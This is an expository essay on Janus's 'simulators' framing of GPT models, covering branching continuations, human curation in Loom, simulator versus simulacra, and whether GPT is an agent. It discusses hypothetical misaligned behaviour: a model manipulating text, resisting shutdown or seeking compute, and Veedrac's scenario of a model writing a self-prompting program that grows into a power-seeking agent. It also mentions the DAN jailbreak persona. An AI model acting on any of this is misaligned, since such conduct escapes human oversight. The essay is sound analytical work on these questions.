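Reynolds and McDonell called language models "multiverse generators", borrowing the image from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in its own branch of the universe. *link to language models are multiverse generators*, a forum post recommending Janus's essay on the same idea, calls it a "playful metaphysical frame" and adds that it apparently helped inspire Loom. The argument requires only a model that assigns probabilities to continuations and a prompt that leaves some details unstated, so it doesn't depend on the physics.

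Every prompt leaves out a lot. Suppose a user types, "Ruth came home on Tuesday night and found her husband sitting in the dark kitchen, with a suitcase beside his chair. 'You said Thursday,' she said."

In one branch he has just come back from a business trip and answers, "They cancelled the last two meetings, so I got an earlier flight." In another he is about to leave her and answers, "I thought it would be easier if you weren't here." Both answers fit the whole prompt, but they imply different facts about the situation before he spoke.

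Reynolds and McDonell call this "interpretational multiplicity", meaning that one description fits several present situations. They distinguish it from "dynamic multiplicity", in which one situation can develop in several ways. For example, once the husband has said he is leaving, he may still go or stay.

GPT-3 received the same text for both branches, so it produced the same probabilities for the husband's first word. The branches began to differ only when the sampling program drew different tokens. Before that, nothing in the network could have determined that the suitcase meant a business trip in one branch and a separation in the other, as a novelist might decide in advance.

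The chosen answer becomes part of the prompt. After the line about the flight, a sentence about dirty shirts in the suitcase becomes more probable, and one about a lawyer becomes less probable. Other facts, such as whether the couple have children, may stay undecided for the whole story. The model can also contradict a settled fact, either by mistake or because the sentence that settled it has dropped out of the context window.

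Reynolds and McDonell argue that people read and write in a similar way. A reader may not know whether a mysterious mentor is good or evil, and follows the story with both possibilities in mind. The writer may not have decided either. The comparison is reasonable, except that a writer who has decided can keep the secret for many pages. If the text and notes don't settle the mentor's character, GPT-3 has no other record of it when it generates the next page.

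### Five husbands in one kitchen

Someone who sees only the second branch will probably think the husband is a coward, and may wonder why GPT-3 wanted to break up the marriage. They are less likely to wonder this if they see all five branches side by side, because in the others he might lie about the suitcase, apologise, or ask what's for dinner, or the narrator might leave him sitting there and describe the rain. No branch is more plausibly what GPT-3 "really" wanted to say than any other.

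*Cyborgism*, a 2023 post about using such tools for research, describes each prompt as defining a probability distribution over texts, and Loom as showing the user a sparse sample of it. Someone who works like this for months gets used to thinking about the whole range of replies. The husband then looks like one thing the network can produce, which is close to the distinction *Simulators* later drew between a simulator and its characters.

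The post also suggests a way to look for a single will in the branches. An agent's choices tend to converge on what it wants, even after something pushes it off course, whereas GPT-3's text diverges after small changes. Janus told Astral Codex Ten about an exception, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had reportedly rewarded for positive sentiment and that ended up steering everything towards wedding parties. Sometimes it found a natural transition, but once it inserted a section break and started a new chapter at a wedding. In Loom, this convergence would appear as branches that begin differently and keep arriving at the same scene.

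The absence of such a pattern is only moderate evidence that a model has no goal of its own. Five continuations of 50 words might be too short to show a slow drift, and some goals would not affect the plot. A model with a preference for long sentences, for example, could still produce the husbands in all five continuations.

### The person who chooses

The biggest difficulty with stories written in Loom is that the user chose the path. A user who picks one of five continuations ten times in a row reads only 50 continuations but selects one path out of 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625. That is about 23 bits of human choice, where one bit is a choice between two equal options.

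Retries in AI Dungeon could make GPT-3 look more coherent than it was, and choices in Loom can similarly make it seem to have a temperament. If one continuation in five is gloomy, a user who keeps only the gloomy ones will have ten in a row after an average of 50 generations. A reader who sees only the finished story could easily conclude that GPT-3 has a bleak outlook.

The 23 bits are an upper limit on how much the choices can steer the story, because someone who picks at random doesn't steer it at all.

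Branwen's reports on poetry involve far less selection. He treated generated writing as a "curation problem" and asked how many samples he had to read to find one worth showing. With the full-size GPT-2, he read 50 to 100 poems for each one he selected. With GPT-3, once he had a good prompt, he kept about one in five, perhaps as many as one in three.

| What the person selects | Odds | Bits of choice |
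|---|---|---|
| A GPT-3 poem | one in 3 to 5 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| A GPT-2 poem | one in 50 to 100 | 5.6 to 6.6 |
| A story from ten choices among five | one in 9,765,625 | 23.2 |

The figures for poems don't include the work of finding the prompt, which is also a kind of selection. Even so, a reader can learn more about GPT-3's usual output from one of those poems than from a long story that someone steered at every paragraph.

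Janus's Harry Potter story went through two rounds of selection. Janus picked the branch, and Scott Alexander then quoted only the best parts of it. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten asked how many branches Janus had considered, and couldn't tell how impressed to be without that number. Another replied that Janus usually publishes the "bits of selection", counting two bits for each choice of one paragraph out of four.

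A third commenter thought this count too low because it ignores branches that the user explores and then abandons. Suppose a user reaches a good story with four bits of selection, looks through hundreds of alternatives without finding a better one, and publishes the first. The commenter argued that this is no longer a four-bit story, comparing the user to a scientist who runs 20 tests and reports only the one that worked. That seems right about how surprised a reader should be, since the user would have published a better alternative if one had turned up. The four bits still measure how much selection it took to get GPT-3 to that particular text. Readers could work out both numbers if the user published the whole tree without deleting any branches.

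Selection can also put ideas into a text. OpenAI's code-davinci-002 generated the essay *language ex machina*, which a person curated in Loom. The curator later said that most of the ideas were their own, or too similar to their own to be an accident, although they had written almost none of the words and never told the model what to argue.

The same problem affects the evidence from Loom's first testers, five people who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3. Reynolds and McDonell praised the stories' "surprisingly long-range coherence", but also explained that users could easily get consistent stories by curating the output. *Cyborgism* presents this as an advantage, because the person can supply the long-term aims that GPT-3 lacks and prune any branch that strays from them. For anyone studying GPT-3 itself, curation is a problem because a purpose that runs through 100 pages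 may well be the user's.

The comparison between neighbouring branches is more reliable. If a user generates five continuations of Ruth's story and publishes all five, nobody has selected among them, and the differences between the husbands come from the model and the sampling. Five continuations at the tenth level of the tree are also unselected, but they all continue a text that the user's nine earlier choices have shaped.

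### Chess engines branch too

One forum commenter liked Loom and found the multiverse description natural, but suspected that it was compelling mostly because people are so good at reading meaning into text. Many things branch. The chess engine Stockfish, the game-playing program AlphaZero and the poker program PioSolver all deal with many options at each step. Anyone can turn the scores of those options into probabilities and draw the result as a tree. The commenter thought one could swap "Stockfish" into the essay and leave the argument almost unchanged, except that it would sound much less profound. (Chess positions can repeat, so the diagram wouldn't strictly be a tree, but the commenter wasn't sure that this mattered.)

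The objection is right that merely generating branching possibilities does not set language models apart, since Shannon's letter counts did that too. It also exposes a weakness in the argument about a single will, because variety alone is no evidence against a fixed goal. If a program picks Stockfish's moves at random but favours those with high scores, it will play a different game every time, and its moves will still tend towards winning in all of them.

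But the scores in the two trees measure different things. Stockfish's score estimates how good a move is for the side that makes it, and this standard applies throughout the tree. GPT-3's probability estimates how likely some text is to come next, so text in which a character makes a terrible decision can score highly. The husband wants to leave in one branch and wants his dinner in another, and neither reply has to serve a goal shared by both branches.

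The undecided facts are another difference, at least from chess, where the position is complete and no later move can reveal that a bishop was really a knight. Poker is a better case for the commenter, because a player doesn't know the opponent's cards and has to consider what they might be as well as how the game might continue. But the rules of Texas hold'em limit the opponent's hand to 1,326 two-card combinations before any cards are visible. Nobody could list all the possibilities for Ruth's kitchen, which include what her husband might want.

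## A simulator and the things it simulates

The same weights produced all five of Ruth's husbands, each of whom existed only in his own branch of the text. In the terms that Janus's *Simulators* introduced in September 2022, the network is a simulator and the husbands are simulacra.

Janus is a "pseudonym by request", according to Astral Codex Ten. Janus's complaint in the essay was largely about vocabulary. The word "agent" had let researchers reason about machines far beyond any that existed, but they had no such word for an extremely capable predictor. Janus thought this was partly why so few people had considered what one would be like.

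Janus says the word "simulator" came to them through use, but they tested it afterwards. They gave GPT a list defining agents, oracles, genies and tools, and had it continue from the heading "Simulators". The continuation described a simulator as optimised to generate realistic models of a system, with realism as the only goal, although it might generate agents and oracles along the way. This summarises the essay well, but it is weak evidence for the theory, since "simulator" is an ordinary English word and the four earlier entries showed what a fifth should look like. Janus only meant to check that the name suggested the right thing. They also included passages written by GPT-3 in the essay, in a distinct style.

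### Earlier versions of the idea

The earliest discussion Janus knew of was *Implications of GPT-2* (2019), a few sentences by the forum user Gurkenglas. Gurkenglas imagined a better model writing one side of a Turing test transcript while a human judge wrote the other. If the model passed, people could have it write the parts of AI safety researchers, who might then solve the field's problems. Gurkenglas called this a source of superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers", which are machines that choose the actions they predict will score highest on some measure.

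One commenter worried that a trained network might produce outputs that bring about future runs in which its predictions are perfect. Gurkenglas replied that training only improves immediate predictions, and that the commenter was imagining ghosts in the machine. The mistake was understandable, because the plan was to create a ghost on purpose, but it should appear only "at the end, when it has a cause". The cause is a transcript in which an intelligent speaker is due to speak. A model that has learned to judge speakers' intelligence, because this helps it predict their next words, will then write something intelligent. Gurkenglas had made most of the distinction drawn in 2022 between a simulator and the things it simulates, but without those terms.

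The philosopher David Chalmers came closer to the wording in July 2020, in *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. He wrote that GPT-3 didn't look much like an agent, and compared it to a chameleon that could take the form of many different agents. He added that it might also be an engine that could drive many agents, and that people should look for agency and consciousness in those. Janus quotes this with approval. The engine comparison suits Janus's purpose better, because a chameleon is an animal that keeps the same appetites when it changes colour.

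Amanda Askell, a researcher at OpenAI, pointed out in the same collection that GPT-3 has no coherent identity or set of beliefs from one context to the next, since many different people wrote its training text. It continues as whichever character the prompt introduces, praising science as Sarah, who likes science, and criticizing it as Bob, who thinks science is nonsense.

The third statement that Janus quotes comes from Blake Lemoine, the subject of The Washington Post's *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (2022). Lemoine had been talking with LaMDA, a Google language model. He said the LaMDA he meant was "not a chatbot. It is a system for generating chatbots." The Washington Post also called LaMDA Google's system for building chatbots. But Lemoine also described it as a sort of hive mind made up of all the chatbots it could create, some of them aware of the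 larger society they belonged to.

Janus put this passage at the head of their discussion of simulacra and labelled it as confusion. In their view, the network isn't made of its characters, any more than the rules of chess are made of games. In a newsletter about the episode, Read suggested that Lemoine had been talking to a role, "a sentient artificial intelligence", whose lines LaMDA was generating. Google's own paper had an example of LaMDA acting as Mount Everest, which nobody took as a description of the network itself. Lemoine did distinguish the larger system from the personality that emerges in a single conversation, and ZDNet's *Sentient?* quotes him on the relationship between them.

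So the main observation was not new in 2022. Janus later wrote in *All of janus's Comments + Replies* that the essay "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things", and that it helped by pointing them out and giving people words for them.

### The rule and the text

Janus uses "simulator" for any model that developers train to predict a data set that supplies its own answers, whether the data are text, pixels or the states of a game. In GPT-3's case, the simulator is the fixed rule that turns a text into probabilities for the next token. A rollout applies this rule again and again:

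$$x_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₜ are the tokens so far, *θ* stands for the network's weights, and ~ means that the sampling program draws the next token from the probabilities on the right. Each step adds a token to the text but leaves *θ* unchanged.

Strictly speaking, the network alone is only a predictor, because something else has to sample each token from its predictions. Janus wrote in one comment that predictors, "with a sampling loop", are simulators. The loop's settings, such as the temperature, therefore also affect the rollout.

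A simulacrum is a pattern in the text that the rule extends. It may be a character, a conversation, a shopping list or a running computer program. *Simulators* at one point equates simulacra with pieces of GPT's output, which is too crude, since two characters in one scene would then be a single simulacrum. Janus was more careful in a short note called "Simulacra are Things", writing that a simulacrum is physically a string of text, but that people often mean one character in it, such as a simulated Eliezer Yudkowsky. The character can end when the scene changes, even though the text goes on.

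How to count simulacra is less clear. Ruth's husband could be one simulacrum who appears in five branches, or five simulacra who share an opening paragraph. Janus accepts both usages and gives the example of DAN, a character that people invoked to get around ChatGPT's restrictions. The name could mean the DAN in one conversation or the whole phenomenon. Anyone making a claim about a simulacrum has to say which they mean, because "He is a coward" may be true of the husband in the second branch but false of the husband across all five.

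The two terms are most useful for questions that seem to have more than one answer. Janus lists several, including whether GPT is delusional, and leaves them as exercises. Suppose GPT-3 continues a story about a man who believes he is Napoleon. The man is deluded, but the network has predicted the story well if he keeps issuing orders to his marshals. To fault the network, someone would have to show that its probabilities were wrong for that kind of text.

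### What training rewards

Janus calls the aim of this kind of training the "simulation objective" and defines it as Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the training distribution. This means the network should give each possible next token the probability it would have among all texts like those in the training data that begin with the text so far.

The strict version of the definition requires a proper scoring rule, which is a way of marking predictions that gives the best expected mark to someone who reports the true probabilities. Log loss is one. A simple improper rule shows why this matters. Suppose developers awarded the network whatever probability it had given to the answer that actually came next. With the writer who is right 70% of the time, a network that put probability *q* on the correct answer would earn an average of

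$$0.7\,q + 0.3\,(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4\,q$$

This is highest when *q* = 1, so training would push the network towards complete certainty, and its rollouts would show a writer who never makes a mistake. Such a network might do well in a quiz, but it would not be simulating the actual writer, who does make mistakes. Log loss instead trains the network to reproduce those mistakes at their true rate.

Janus argues that as predictions improve, rollouts become harder to tell from samples of the training text. This is right in the limit, but a small error in prediction can make a large difference to a long rollout. In a rollout the network continues its own output, whereas in training it continues only real text. If one token in 1,000 differs from the one a perfect predictor would have drawn, about 63% of 1,000-token rollouts will contain at least one such departure, and everything after a departure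 builds on it.

Developers use the simulation objective to score the network, but training may not produce what they are scoring for. Janus allows for this by calling GPT a simulator "insofar as it is inner-aligned", that is, provided that the trained network aims at prediction and hasn't acquired some other objective. But they also define simulators as models trained in a certain way, without this condition. If the training is enough, "GPT-3 is a simulator" is true by definition and implies nothing about what the network will do. It has such implications only if it also requires inner alignment, in which case it could be false.

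### Gliders, physics and two exam papers

A simple example of the distinction is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on a grid of squares, each either live or dead. At every step, a live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other square dies or stays dead. Five live squares in the right arrangement make a glider, which reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. The rule contains no description of gliders, and under the same rule a two-by-two block of live squares on its own never changes.

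GPT-3's weights correspond to the rule of Conway's Game of Life, the text so far to the grid, and a character to a glider. If a glider hits something and breaks up, the rule still applies to the debris, much as GPT-3 continues a story after a character dies. Asking whether the Game of Life moves diagonally confuses the rule with the glider, which is one of the patterns it produces.

Janus mainly compares GPT to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a rock and a cat, and they have no goals even though the cat does. They also govern animals with opposite goals. Janus makes a similar claim about GPT, the prediction orthogonality thesis, which is that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals.

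*Simulators* applies the comparison to exams. The laws of physics govern the pen of a student who fails a chemistry exam just as they govern the pen of one who passes, but nobody says that the laws of physics failed chemistry. Janus complains that people do say GPT-3 got a question wrong, when they have seen only one test-taker that GPT-3 produced from one prompt. Because so many prompts are possible, the first one somebody tries is unlikely to produce the best test-taker available.

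The physics comparison also suggests how a network could learn to continue situations that nobody has written about. A physicist who could watch every possible starting condition an unlimited number of times could predict outcomes by counting them, without a theory. For text, counting fails once the openings are more than a few tokens long, because there are too many possible openings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token openings, while OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. Most of those openings are gibberish, but an ordinary page of new writing still contains many ten-token runs that nobody has written before. To predict what follows them, the network has to find regularities that hold across many texts, as a physicist sums up many observations in a law.

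The law the model learns could still be wrong. Janus notes that many different rules might predict the training text equally well but make different predictions about everything else. A simulation with the wrong laws still runs, but it drifts from reality systematically.

### Where the comparison with physics fails

In the exam example, a real student's knowledge of chemistry belongs to the student, not to the laws of physics. Janus warns that this conclusion doesn't carry over to GPT-3. A prompt that ends "The chemistry student wrote:" contains no chemistry, so whatever the simulated student gets right has to come from the model's weights.

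Physics and GPT-3 differ in the sizes of the rule and the state. The known laws of physics are short, but the state of the universe is so large that, according to Janus, nobody can compute its future. GPT-3 has a large rule, made up of 175 billion numbers, and a state of at most 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. It therefore makes sense to ask how much chemistry GPT-3's weights contain, though it would be silly to ask the same about the laws of physics. The exam example still supports the narrower point that one failed exam doesn't answer that question.

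The comparison also fails because a text leaves out most of the situation that produced it. In the Game of Life, the next step depends only on the grid. A letter from a clinic might begin, "Dear Mr Hall, the result of your test was". The person who wrote the real letter knew the result, but it isn't in the text so far. If 8% of such letters go on to say "positive", a good predictor gives "positive" a probability of 8%. That probability reflects information missing from the text, since the real result was fixed before the letter was written. In the rollout, the sampling program picks the result.

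Janus calls such simulations "partially observed" and "lazily-rendered", meaning that the model fills in details only when the text needs them, as it did with the husband's suitcase. This keeps the state small, so the simulation takes far less computation than one that tracked every object in the clinic. But the network must have learned a good deal about clinics, letters and patients.

Unlike the squares on Conway's grid, the words on a page are also evidence of what kind of text it is, and GPT-3 has to use all of them to make predictions. If the date at the top of the letter is 1912, the network should expect different diseases, different treatments and more formal sentences, even though the date doesn't cause any of these.

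### BERT, hidden hands, daydreams and SimCity

Janus admits that the category has fuzzy boundaries. The essay's appendix compares ten systems on six properties:

- **Self-supervised:** the system learns from data that supply their own answers.
- **Simulation objective:** training pushes it towards the true probabilities in those data.
- **Rollouts:** it naturally produces a sequence of states, each from the one before.
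- **Separate:** the system is a different thing from what it simulates, and can simulate many things.
- **Random:** it deals in probabilities.
- **Evidential:** it treats its input as partial evidence about a situation.

| System | Self-supervised | Simulation objective | Rollouts | Separate | Random | Evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Learned model of an environment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
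| BERT | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Image-generating adversarial network | yes | unclear | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Human imagination | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SimCity | no | not applicable | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Game of Life | no | not applicable | yes | yes | no | no |

Janus chose the six properties to describe GPT, so GPT's full row isn't evidence of anything. The learned model in the second row is part of some reinforcement-learning systems. In a game, for example, it predicts what will happen after each possible move, and another part of the system uses those predictions to choose a move. This model also has all six properties, though it contains no text, so the category isn't limited to chatbots.

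BERT is a language model that Google built in 2018. It was trained to fill in words hidden in the middle of a passage, using the words on both sides. Given "The ___ barked at the postman", it should favour "dog". BERT meets the definition based on training, since it predicts text and the text supplies the answers. But filling one gap doesn't naturally lead to another, so nothing unfolds over time, which Janus's idea of simulation also requires. A programmer could make BERT continue a passage by adding a blank at the end, having BERT fill it, and repeating. BERT's place in the table therefore depends on the word "naturally" in the list of properties, and partly on how people use the model.

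A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that classifies images as real or generated. The generator never sees a real image, and training rewards it when the discriminator classifies its images as real. With unlimited training, its images should become indistinguishable from real ones, and the simulation objective has the same ideal result. In practice, GANs fail in different ways from models trained on the simulation objective. Janus describes a GAN that always draws anime characters with their hands out of sight, because hands are hard to draw.

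A generator that draws hands badly can do better by hiding them. Suppose that 60% of real drawings show hands, and that the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated drawings. If the generator never draws hands, 100 of every 140 drawings without hands are generated, so an ideal discriminator would give each of them a 71% chance of being fake, compared with, say, 95% for a drawing with a mangled hand.

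A network trained on log loss can't avoid hands this way, because the data set fixes which drawings it has to predict. If it gave hands a probability of 1%, its average loss on whether hands appear would be 2.77 nats, compared with 0.67 if it gave the correct 60%. Janus imagines a text-writing GAN that steers conversations away from topics likely to expose it as a machine, and says they would be willing to call that GAN an agent who wants to roleplay accurately, but they don't say this of GPT. The two cases differ in whether training rewards the network for choosing its own situations.

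Human imagination lacks only the simulation objective. People learn partly by predicting what they will see and hear, but innate structure and rewards also shape their imagination. Someone who rehearses an argument with their boss may well imagine winning more often than the evidence warrants. The rehearsal is a rollout and can have several characters, but nothing has trained the person to give each outcome its true probability.

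SimCity, a computer game in which the player builds and runs a city, has only three of the six properties, though many people would think of it first as an example of a simulator. Its programmers wrote the rules by hand, so it has no training text to match. It also keeps a full record of the city. When the player knocks down a power station, the program calculates which districts lose electricity without having to infer what sort of city it is. GPT-3 would have to infer that, because it has only a few pages about the city.

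## Is GPT an agent?

*Simulators* argues that some of GPT's characters are agents but that the network producing them is not one. This matters because the standard worries about power-seeking AI are about agents.

### One policy, many characters

Researchers call a trained network a policy when they think of it as a rule that maps inputs to outputs. If developers train a policy to play chess by rewarding it for wins, the policy itself is the agent that tries to win. Janus writes that nobody had ever claimed the policy and the agent must be the same. People had assumed it because it tends to be true of systems trained by reinforcement learning.

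The same GPT policy produces characters with opposite goals, like the guard and Mara. It can put several of them in one scene, and it stops producing them when the scene ends. It also writes their failures. Ambitious villains in stories often fail through a careless mistake, such as not checking a lock, so a good predictor will write that mistake even after pages about the villain's plans. A network that shared the villain's goal would have him avoid the mistake.

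The training text is also a poor guide to pursuing any one goal. The people in it want incompatible things and rarely do what would serve them best. Much of the text, such as the year in a date stamp, isn't anybody's attempt to achieve anything, and learning to predict it improves the network's knowledge without making it a better agent. Log loss also rewards a network for spreading its probability across several possibilities when it is unsure, whereas a utility maximizer has no reason to act more randomly because it knows less. Janus concedes that anything can trivially be described as maximizing something, but argues that such a description summarizes GPT's training text badly. They conclude that lower loss doesn't necessarily make the network or its characters better agents.

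As in the library scene, though, the network's ability to play characters with opposing goals shows only that it doesn't share those characters' goals. It could still have a goal of its own, just as an actor who plays a murderer one night and a detective the next may want applause both times.

The contrast with reinforcement learning is also less clear than the chess example suggests. One commenter asked why Janus was so confident that reinforcement learning creates agents. If developers rewarded a network for arguing whichever side of a dispute they named, it would produce characters with opposed aims, as GPT does. The difference may come partly from the variety in GPT's training, and not only from the training method.

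### The prediction orthogonality thesis

Janus generalises the observation about characters. The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, an older idea in AI safety that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. Janus also assumes that agents are predictable in principle. It follows that for every combination of intelligence and goal, there is an agent a model could predict. If a model predicts that agent's actions one at a time, and a program writes each one down, the result is the agent's behaviour.

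According to the prediction orthogonality thesis, a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any objectives and any degree of skill, within the limits of the model's own power.

A model's predictive ability limits how capable its characters can be, but doesn't set a minimum. A model that can't work out a grandmaster's moves can't write a convincing grandmaster. A model that can might also write a beginner, or a father who is trying to lose at chess to his daughter without her noticing. The father is hard to predict without a good idea of which moves would win. More predictive power doesn't push the characters towards being cleverer, and the thing predicted need not be an agent, since a model could also predict the weather.

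The thesis covers what a model can simulate, but not what it will simulate. Which agents actually appear depends on the prompt and on what the model has learned from its training text, which may contain little that helps it simulate an agent with a goal nobody has written about. An agent that is predictable in principle may also be too complicated for a particular network with a 2,048-token context window to simulate.

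Janus adds in a footnote that the thesis assumes inner alignment. A network that had acquired some goal other than prediction might portray certain agents unfaithfully, for example by making its enemies stupid. Because the thesis assumes that GPT has no goal of its own, it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

Janus also notes that GPT doesn't seem to care which agent it simulates, or whether the scene ends and the agent disappears. Alignment researchers call a machine corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. GPT is corrigible only in a weaker sense, since it doesn't resist correction but doesn't welcome it either. Janus adds that a simulated character might object if they knew what was happening.

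### An actor who only cares about the part

Gwern Branwen described GPT differently in an online chat that *Simulators* cites. He said that people who use GPT for long enough begin to think of it as an agent that only cares about playing a lot of roles. This explains the guard and Mara as easily as the simulator view does, because such an agent would play either role.

Janus thinks this is like calling physics an agent that only cares about moving the universe along according to the laws of physics. The extra agent explains nothing, and it suggests predictions that Janus considers doubtful. An agent that valued predicting text correctly should do three things when it got the chance:

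- make the text easier to predict, perhaps by writing something duller;
- improve its own ability to predict;
- stop people from shutting it down.

These predictions apply only to an actor who cares about future performances. An actor who cares only about getting the present line right has no reason to shorten the play or lock the theatre doors. That actor would behave exactly as a simulator does, so the disagreement would be about which word to use.

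After talking to Branwen, Janus described his view as closer to seeing physics as an agent that minimizes free energy, a quantity also used in some theories of the brain. Janus doesn't attribute the more worrying version to him. They thought the free-energy view might imply that a model able to predict a changing world must learn much the same kind of thinking as an agent. Evidence about the model's characters can't settle that claim, because it is about how the network works.

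### Why duller text earns nothing in training

Janus's main argument against the actor is that training gives GPT no direct incentive for any of the three behaviours. Suppose that after a certain opening, one training text in ten continues with a long row of dashes, which is trivial to predict. The other nine continue with prose that costs even a good predictor 100 nats. If the network gives the first dash a probability of *q*, its average loss over the whole passage is

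$$L(q) = -0.1\,\ln q - 0.9\,\ln(1-q) + 0.9 \times 100$$

The last term is the loss on the prose. It doesn't contain *q*, because somebody wrote the text before the network processed it. Raising *q* from 10% to 90% increases the network's loss on the first token from 0.33 to 2.08 nats without making an easily predicted row of dashes any more likely, so the prose still adds 90 nats on average.

The result would be different if the network's own samples determined what came next. At *q* = 90%, prose would follow only a tenth of the time, adding an average of 10 nats to the loss, so a network scored on the total could reduce it by favouring dashes. The image generator that hides its characters' hands benefits in this way. GPT can't, because its outputs during training never become part of the text on which it is scored. For the same reason, GPT can't lower its loss by producing an output that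 obtains more computing power or persuades an engineer to leave it running.

Adam Jermyn, an alignment researcher, questioned Janus about this in the comments. He liked the prediction orthogonality thesis, which he said captured why he was more hopeful about aligning language models than many other kinds of models. But he wondered whether GPT might accept a slightly worse prediction of one token if that made the next one easier to predict.

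Janus replied that it depended on what he meant. Training encourages the network to do internal work at one token that will help it with later tokens, and this may make its prediction of the current token less accurate. But it doesn't encourage the network to prefer a token because of what would follow if that token entered the text. Jermyn then restated the argument in terms that Janus agreed with. The model doesn't control the next token during training, so it has no incentive to influence the world. It might still end up trying to make its own predictions come true, but training doesn't specifically select for that.

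### Preparing for later tokens

GPT's design, the transformer, makes the internal work possible. At each token, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which it can look up at later tokens. When training changes the weights to reduce the loss on a later token, it also changes the earlier computations that fed into that prediction.

*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a follow-up from 2023, gives the example of a model that reads the name "Eiffel Tower" and starts to retrieve facts about the tower, such as its location, although the next word is probably just "is". The facts become useful several words later if the model has to predict the city. A commenter in *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs* wrote that a model won't output a bad prediction when it has a better one, but it doesn't use all its computation to find the better one.

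*How LLMs are and are not myopic* also reports an attempt to remove this preparation. The experimenters trained four ordinary transformers and four in which training could not adjust earlier computations to reduce the loss on later tokens. The models had between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The change made little difference to the smallest model but harmed performance more as size increased. The experiments were informal and the post gives no figures, so they only hint that larger models rely more on preparation.

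A model can also take later words into account when predicting the next one. In December 2022, in the discussion *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, Branwen described giving GPT-3 a prompt about a fierce orange predator from India that ended "The animal in the cage is". GPT-3 gave "a", which fits "tiger", a higher probability than "an". When he changed the animal to a clever orange ape from Indonesia, the split between "a" and "an" was about 55 to 45. He attributed the remaining probability of "a" to the many people who write "a orangutan".

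He argued that GPT-3 must have inferred the animal before choosing the article. He admitted that the two prompts differed in several words, so a cruder association could have helped. But even if he was right, the inference made the next token easier to predict, and GPT-3 did not choose "an" to make the word after it easier to predict.

| What the network might do | Example | Does training on existing text reward it? |
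|---|---|---|
| Infer later words to predict the next one | Favour "an" because "orangutan" is likely | Yes |
| Compute something now for use at a later token | Retrieve the Eiffel Tower's location | Yes |
| Choose a token because it leads to easier text | Start a row of dashes | No |

Only the last of these would support the idea that an actor manipulates the text, so evidence that GPT looks ahead does not support it.

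### What the network might want anyway

A trained network may still have a goal that its training didn't reward. Imagine two networks that predict real text equally well. One does only that, while the other also starts steering towards dashes when it recognises text that it generated itself. All the text in training is real, so both networks get the same loss, and the developers can't tell from the loss which one they have built.

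There is some reason to expect the simpler network, because the extra machinery does not improve prediction and takes up capacity that could. But a goal might also come from machinery that does improve prediction. To predict what a skilled planner will write, a network may need to be able to plan, and some researchers suspect that this ability could end up serving goals of its own. Janus allows for such a failure, but points out that a network that did come to pursue goals in the world might pursue something other than text prediction, so the keen role-player would be only one of many possibilities.

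The second network would have to notice that it was reading its own output. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports that larger models often do become aware of this, because generated text drifts away from the kind of text people write. A sceptical commenter asked for a reproducible demonstration. Another said they had seen the same thing but were not allowed to share the outputs. This is too little evidence to draw a conclusion, and a model that writes "I am a language model" may only be continuing a story about one.

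The incentive argument also depends on the training text being independent of the model. That is a safe assumption for GPT-3's data, but less safe when developers train on pages that earlier models wrote. One commenter on *Simulators* imagined telling a model that it is a misaligned agent, asking what it would like to say to influence its successors, and including the answer in their training data. The model's output would then affect a later network, but writing it would not lower the original model's loss.

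### A better way to get paperclips

A network without goals can still be dangerous. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), which *Simulators* cites, argues this through a story about a very capable GPT. The model has no wants, remembers nothing between runs, and can think for only the equivalent of about ten seconds at a time. Its owner has read the arguments about dangerous agents and is confident that the model isn't one.

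A model's owner asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs that code. The model produces this program without scheming to escape, because it is good at answering questions and a program that keeps trying things is a good answer to this one.

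The owner doesn't run the program, but Veedrac describes what might happen if they did. The program might crash, or place a dozen orders for paperclips. With a clever enough model, one of the many copies might suggest keeping track of the time, another might record results in a database, and the best-organised group might shut down the rest. The programs and their repeated calls to the model would then form an agent, though the model's weights would not have changed.

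Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at finding things that work, and that agents are merely the most accessible way for that ability to do harm. The story is a thought experiment that assumes the model's answers are far better than anything in its training text. The model is also tuned to give good answers, whereas a base model might have continued the owner's question with a second question about staplers. Veedrac also accepts that it is easier not to run the program when no intelligent agent is trying to get it run.

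The objection is therefore to the reassurance someone might take from Janus's claim that the network lacks goals, not to the claim itself. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, was cautiously reassured. In the comments on *Simulators*, she wrote that simulated agents might seek power, but that this seemed less concerning than a network that did so itself. Vojtech Kovarik replied that a model might behave well with most prompts and catastrophically with a few, and that nobody would know until they tried them. Krakovna thought this sensitivity to prompts could also reduce the risk, because a user's next input might interrupt a dangerous character before it could finish a long plan.

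### What anyone had tested

By the end of 2022, the observation that started the argument was well supported, because many people had watched one set of weights produce characters with opposed aims. Hardly anyone had studied whether a base model also steers text towards a goal of its own.

Murphy and Megan published the closest experiment late that year. They told models to choose at random between two options, labelled A and B, and compared the probabilities of the two letters. In the main set of 1,088 prompts, one option was abusive or false and the other was friendly, such as an offer of help. Four base GPT-3 models showed almost no preference. Three of the four versions that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions leaned towards the friendly option.

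Murphy and Megan had hoped to learn whether the trained models avoided a letter because of the words that would have to follow it. They later realised that a model could instead have learned to avoid a letter that appears next to abuse in the prompt. The prompts were also less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers made them by combining about 32 pairs of options with about 25 templates.

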